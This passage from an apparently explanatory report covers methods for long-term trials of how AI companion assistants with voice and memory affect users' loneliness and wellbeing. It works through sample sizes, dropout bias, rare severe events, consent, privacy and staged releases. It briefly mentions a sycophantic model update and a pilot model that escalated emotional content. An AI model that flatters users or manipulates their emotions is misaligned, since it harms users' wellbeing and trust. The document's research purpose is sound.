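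where *d* is the smallest effect the researchers want to be able to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms. If the assistant has no effect, chance alone will produce a difference this many standard errors from zero, in either direction, only 5% of the time. (A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate.) The 0.84 provides 80% power, meaning that if the effect is real, four trials out of five will detect it. The 2 is there because both groups contribute chance error.

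For an effect of *d* = 0.2, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.04 = 392 participants per group. Fang and colleagues used a loneliness scale that runs from 1 to 4, with a standard deviation of 0.77, so an effect of this size would be a difference of about 0.15 points.

| Situation | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| *d* = 0.2 | 392 |
| *d* = 0.1 | 1,568 |
| *d* = 0.2, and 11% drop out | About 440 |
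| *d* = 0.2, and 63% drop out | About 1,060 |
| *d* = 0.2, with a starting score that correlates 0.7 with the final score | About 200 |

Halving the effect size, *d*, quadruples the number of people needed, because the sample-size formula divides by *d* squared. To allow for attrition, researchers divide that number by the share of people who stay. If 11% drop out, roughly the loss Kirk and colleagues had over a month, 392 becomes 392 ÷ 0.89, or about 440. The 63% figure comes from the year-long Character.AI survey by Zhang and colleagues.

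Measuring people before the trial reduces the number of participants needed. People who start out lonelier than others usually end up lonelier too, and with a correlation of 0.7, starting scores account for 0.7², or 49%, of the variation in final scores. Adjusting for starting scores leaves only 51% of the variation to obscure the effect, so researchers need 392 × 0.51 people, or about 200. The reduction would be smaller if the correlation weakened over six months. This method doesn't work for emotional dependence on the assistant, which nobody can measure before people have used it.

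The trial could reasonably enrol 750 people in each of its five groups, or 3,750 in total. If 30% drop out and the correlation is 0.7, the researchers could detect an effect of voice or memory as small as *d* = 0.09, and a difference between all the assistant groups and the waiting group of about 0.10.

They would find it much harder to tell whether voice and memory strengthen each other. This requires comparing the effect of voice with memory to its effect without memory, and each estimate has its own chance error. For the same power, researchers need four times as many people as they would to detect an effect of the same size from a single feature. The trial could detect an interaction only if it reached about 0.17. Interactions between features are the main reason Afridi and colleagues gave for studying multimodal models over time, so a trial that tests their argument has to be large.

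### Severe but rare events

Some of the worst harms, such as a suicide attempt or a lasting delusion, may be too rare for a trial of this size to detect. Suppose none of the 3,000 people with an assistant has such an experience. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no cases would be about 5% (0.999^3000), so the researchers could rule out rates above about one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. At just under that rate, a product with 10 million users could still harm nearly 10,000 of them.

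Even this requires the researchers to know what happened to all 3,000 participants. If they lose touch with 900, the limit rises to about one in 700, and the missing people may include those who were harmed.

Showing that an assistant causes rare events is even harder. To detect an increase from one case in 1,000 people to two, with the same power and threshold as before, a trial would need about 23,500 people in each group. Researchers would have to look for such cases in conversation logs and incident reports, then investigate them individually.

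### When harm makes people leave

Recruiting extra people replaces the numbers lost to dropout but does not correct the bias that arises if harmed users are more likely to leave. Suppose voice harms 100 of 1,000 users and text harms 50 of 1,000, and half of the harmed users in each group drop out while everyone else stays. The researchers would find harm in 50 of the remaining 950 voice users and 25 of the remaining 975 text users. They would measure a difference of about 2.7 percentage points instead of the true 5.

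Researchers should treat leaving the assistant and leaving the study as separate events, and pay participants the same amount for surveys whether or not they still use the assistant. The later wellbeing of people who quit is as relevant as anyone else's. Zhang and colleagues kept 108 people in their analysis who had stopped using Character.AI.

Some participants will drop out of a long-term study. Researchers can give more weight to similar participants who stayed, but this corrects only for traits the researchers measured. They can also calculate the best and worst cases. If 700 of 1,000 participants answer and 35 report harm, the true share is between 3.5% and 33.5%, depending on what happened to the other 300. A range this wide is of little use, so it would be worth paying interviewers to trace a random sample of the dropouts.

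### Being watched

People who know that researchers are logging their conversations might avoid mentioning their debts, or see friends more often because they keep answering survey questions about their friendships.

If every group has the same surveys, participants' reactions to being studied should partly cancel out when researchers compare the groups. But the trial will still underestimate the harm if observation suppresses the behaviour under study. For example, someone who would have talked to the voice assistant until 3 a.m. may go to bed because a researcher will see the log.

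Researchers can test whether repeated surveys affect participants by randomly assigning half of each group to take every survey and the other half to take only the first and last. If the two halves answer the final survey differently, the extra surveys have affected people.

### Updates during the study

The simplest way to deal with updates is to prevent them. Kirk and colleagues could keep their model unchanged because they used one with downloadable weights, although it was far smaller than the leading models. A company in a trial could promise to keep one version running and change it only for urgent security repairs. But participants might lose interest in an outdated assistant while their friends use better ones.

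If an update is unavoidable, every group should get it on the same day. Velez and colleagues made the same mid-study platform changes for all participants, which kept the comparison between groups fair. Staggered enrolment also helps researchers tell whether a change comes with the update or with a particular month of use. If people join in January, March and May, for example, a June update reaches them after about five months, three months or one month of use.

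### Questions that change their meaning

A person may give the same answer to a question at different points in a study but mean something different by it. "I trust the assistant" might mean in the first week that its recipes sound right, and by the sixth month that she lets it reply to her employer. Cha points out that people's idea of harm can also change as they learn to recognise it.

Researchers can check whether participants' use of a rating scale has changed by having them rate the same fictional person every time, such as a man who checks the assistant's medical advice but not its travel directions. If participants rate his trust in the assistant as 4 out of 5 in January and 3 in June, based on the same description, they have probably begun to use the scale differently. The researchers can then account for this when they interpret participants' ratings of themselves.

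Researchers should also keep the wording of their questions the same throughout the study. Zhang and colleagues first asked people to pick their main reason for using chatbots, then a year later asked them to rate each reason separately. The second version allows for mixed motives, but its answers can't be directly compared with the first set to measure change.

### Testing many outcomes

A study that tests four outcomes, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has about a 19% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) of at least one false alarm if the outcomes are unrelated. A simple correction divides the 5% threshold by four, to 1.25%. Detecting *d* = 0.2 would then take about 557 people per group instead of 392. In the invented trial, the smallest detectable effect of voice or memory would rise from about 0.09 to 0.10, and the smallest detectable interaction from 0.17 to 0.21.

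Kirk and colleagues and Akbulut and colleagues used a less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results reported as significant. Suppose the four *p*-values, from smallest to largest, are 0.004, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20. Researchers compare them in order with 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05, find the largest *p*-value that is within its limit, and count that result and all those with smaller *p*-values as significant. Here three results are significant, but only the first would be under the simple correction. Researchers looking for early warnings have good reason to use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, though a regulator deciding whether to ban a feature might prefer the simple correction because it is stricter.

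### Protecting participants

Exposing people to an assistant to study whether it harms them is more defensible when the assistant is already on sale, the evidence is uncertain and the trial offers more protection than ordinary use. It would be much harder to justify making the assistant more manipulative than any real product.

Researchers should look for obvious dangers before the trial begins. They could test the model with simulated users, then run a small pilot. In a two-day pilot with 119 people, Akbulut and colleagues noticed that their model sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation, and changed its instructions. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button that ended the conversation and alerted the research team. Participants used it only for technical problems, but it could matter more in a six-month trial that includes vulnerable people.

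The trial also needs rules for when to stop, both for individual participants and for the whole study. If a participant reports suicidal thoughts, a clinician should contact them promptly and, if necessary, end their access to the assistant. The researchers would keep surveying that person and count their results in the group they were first assigned to, because leaving them out would hide the harm.

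An independent committee would decide whether to stop the whole trial. It might pause recruitment if, say, three people in one group needed urgent psychiatric care for reasons that appeared connected to the assistant. It should set a very strict threshold for early results on average effects, because repeated checks increase the risk of a false alarm. Five evenly spaced checks at the usual 5% threshold would raise that risk to about 14%.

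Consent at the start of a study is not enough, because participants can't know then what they will later tell an assistant. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dynamic consent, which lets people change their permissions as the study goes on. Each month, participants could see what the researchers have collected and delete any of it. Akbulut and colleagues let people request the deletion of all their data after learning the study's purpose. The researchers in the invented trial should report how much data people delete, because participants may delete the most sensitive conversations first.

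Camera recordings need the strictest limits, because they may show people who have agreed to nothing. The researchers would have the device count events and discard the images. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest local differential privacy, in which each device adds random errors to its answers before sending them. For example, a device might have to report whether the camera captured a bystander that day. It tosses a virtual coin, tells the truth on heads, and gives a random yes or no on tails. If 40% of the reports are "yes", the researchers can work out the true share:

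0.5 × true share + 0.25 = 0.40, so the true share is 30%.

Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is true. This makes the estimate less precise, so in this example the researchers would need more than four times as many reports to get the same precision.

### When the results arrive after the model has gone

With recruitment and analysis, a six-month trial could easily take more than a year. By then the company may have replaced the model several times, and critics can fairly question whether the results are still useful.

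A trial can estimate the effect of memory by comparing people who use the same model with and without it, so the finding may apply to later models that use memory in a similar way. Some evidence already supports this. Memory had few effects in Kirk and colleagues' 2025 trial, and it did not make people feel closer to the model in Akbulut and colleagues' 2026 trial. Two trials cannot establish a general rule, especially since neither used voice.

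Other results would go out of date quickly. The number of wrong answers people accept depends on how often a model is wrong, and the rate of severe events depends on its safeguards. The effect of a particular voice may disappear when that voice is withdrawn. Even the effect of memory could change if a new model asks more personal questions.

Researchers can check how far an old result applies to a new model by measuring the old and new models' behaviour in the same way. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models on the scale they used for their own steered versions, which let them place newer models on their dose curve. If a new model falls outside the range the original trial covered, researchers could run a four-week trial with a few hundred people to look for large differences before repeating the full study.

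A company can also study a feature while releasing it. Suppose 40,000 users agree to take part, and the company randomly assigns them to get a memory feature now or after two, four or six months. For the first two months, researchers can compare the 10,000 people who have memory with the 30,000 who are still waiting. If they see no severe events among the 10,000, they can rule out rates above about one in 3,300, and the company can release the feature to the next group. If they find harm, the company can stop the release with three-quarters of the users unexposed.

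OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic update used the same basic method as a staged release, but it relied on ratings and patterns of use. To find these harms, a staged release would need to measure outcomes chosen at the start of the trial. It would also need informed consent, which people do not give merely by opening an app.

Staged release is seriously limited for studying slow harms because after six months everyone has the feature and no comparison group remains. The company could pay a few thousand volunteers to wait for a second year. Some would switch to a rival assistant that already had memory, so the researchers would have to keep surveying them after they left.
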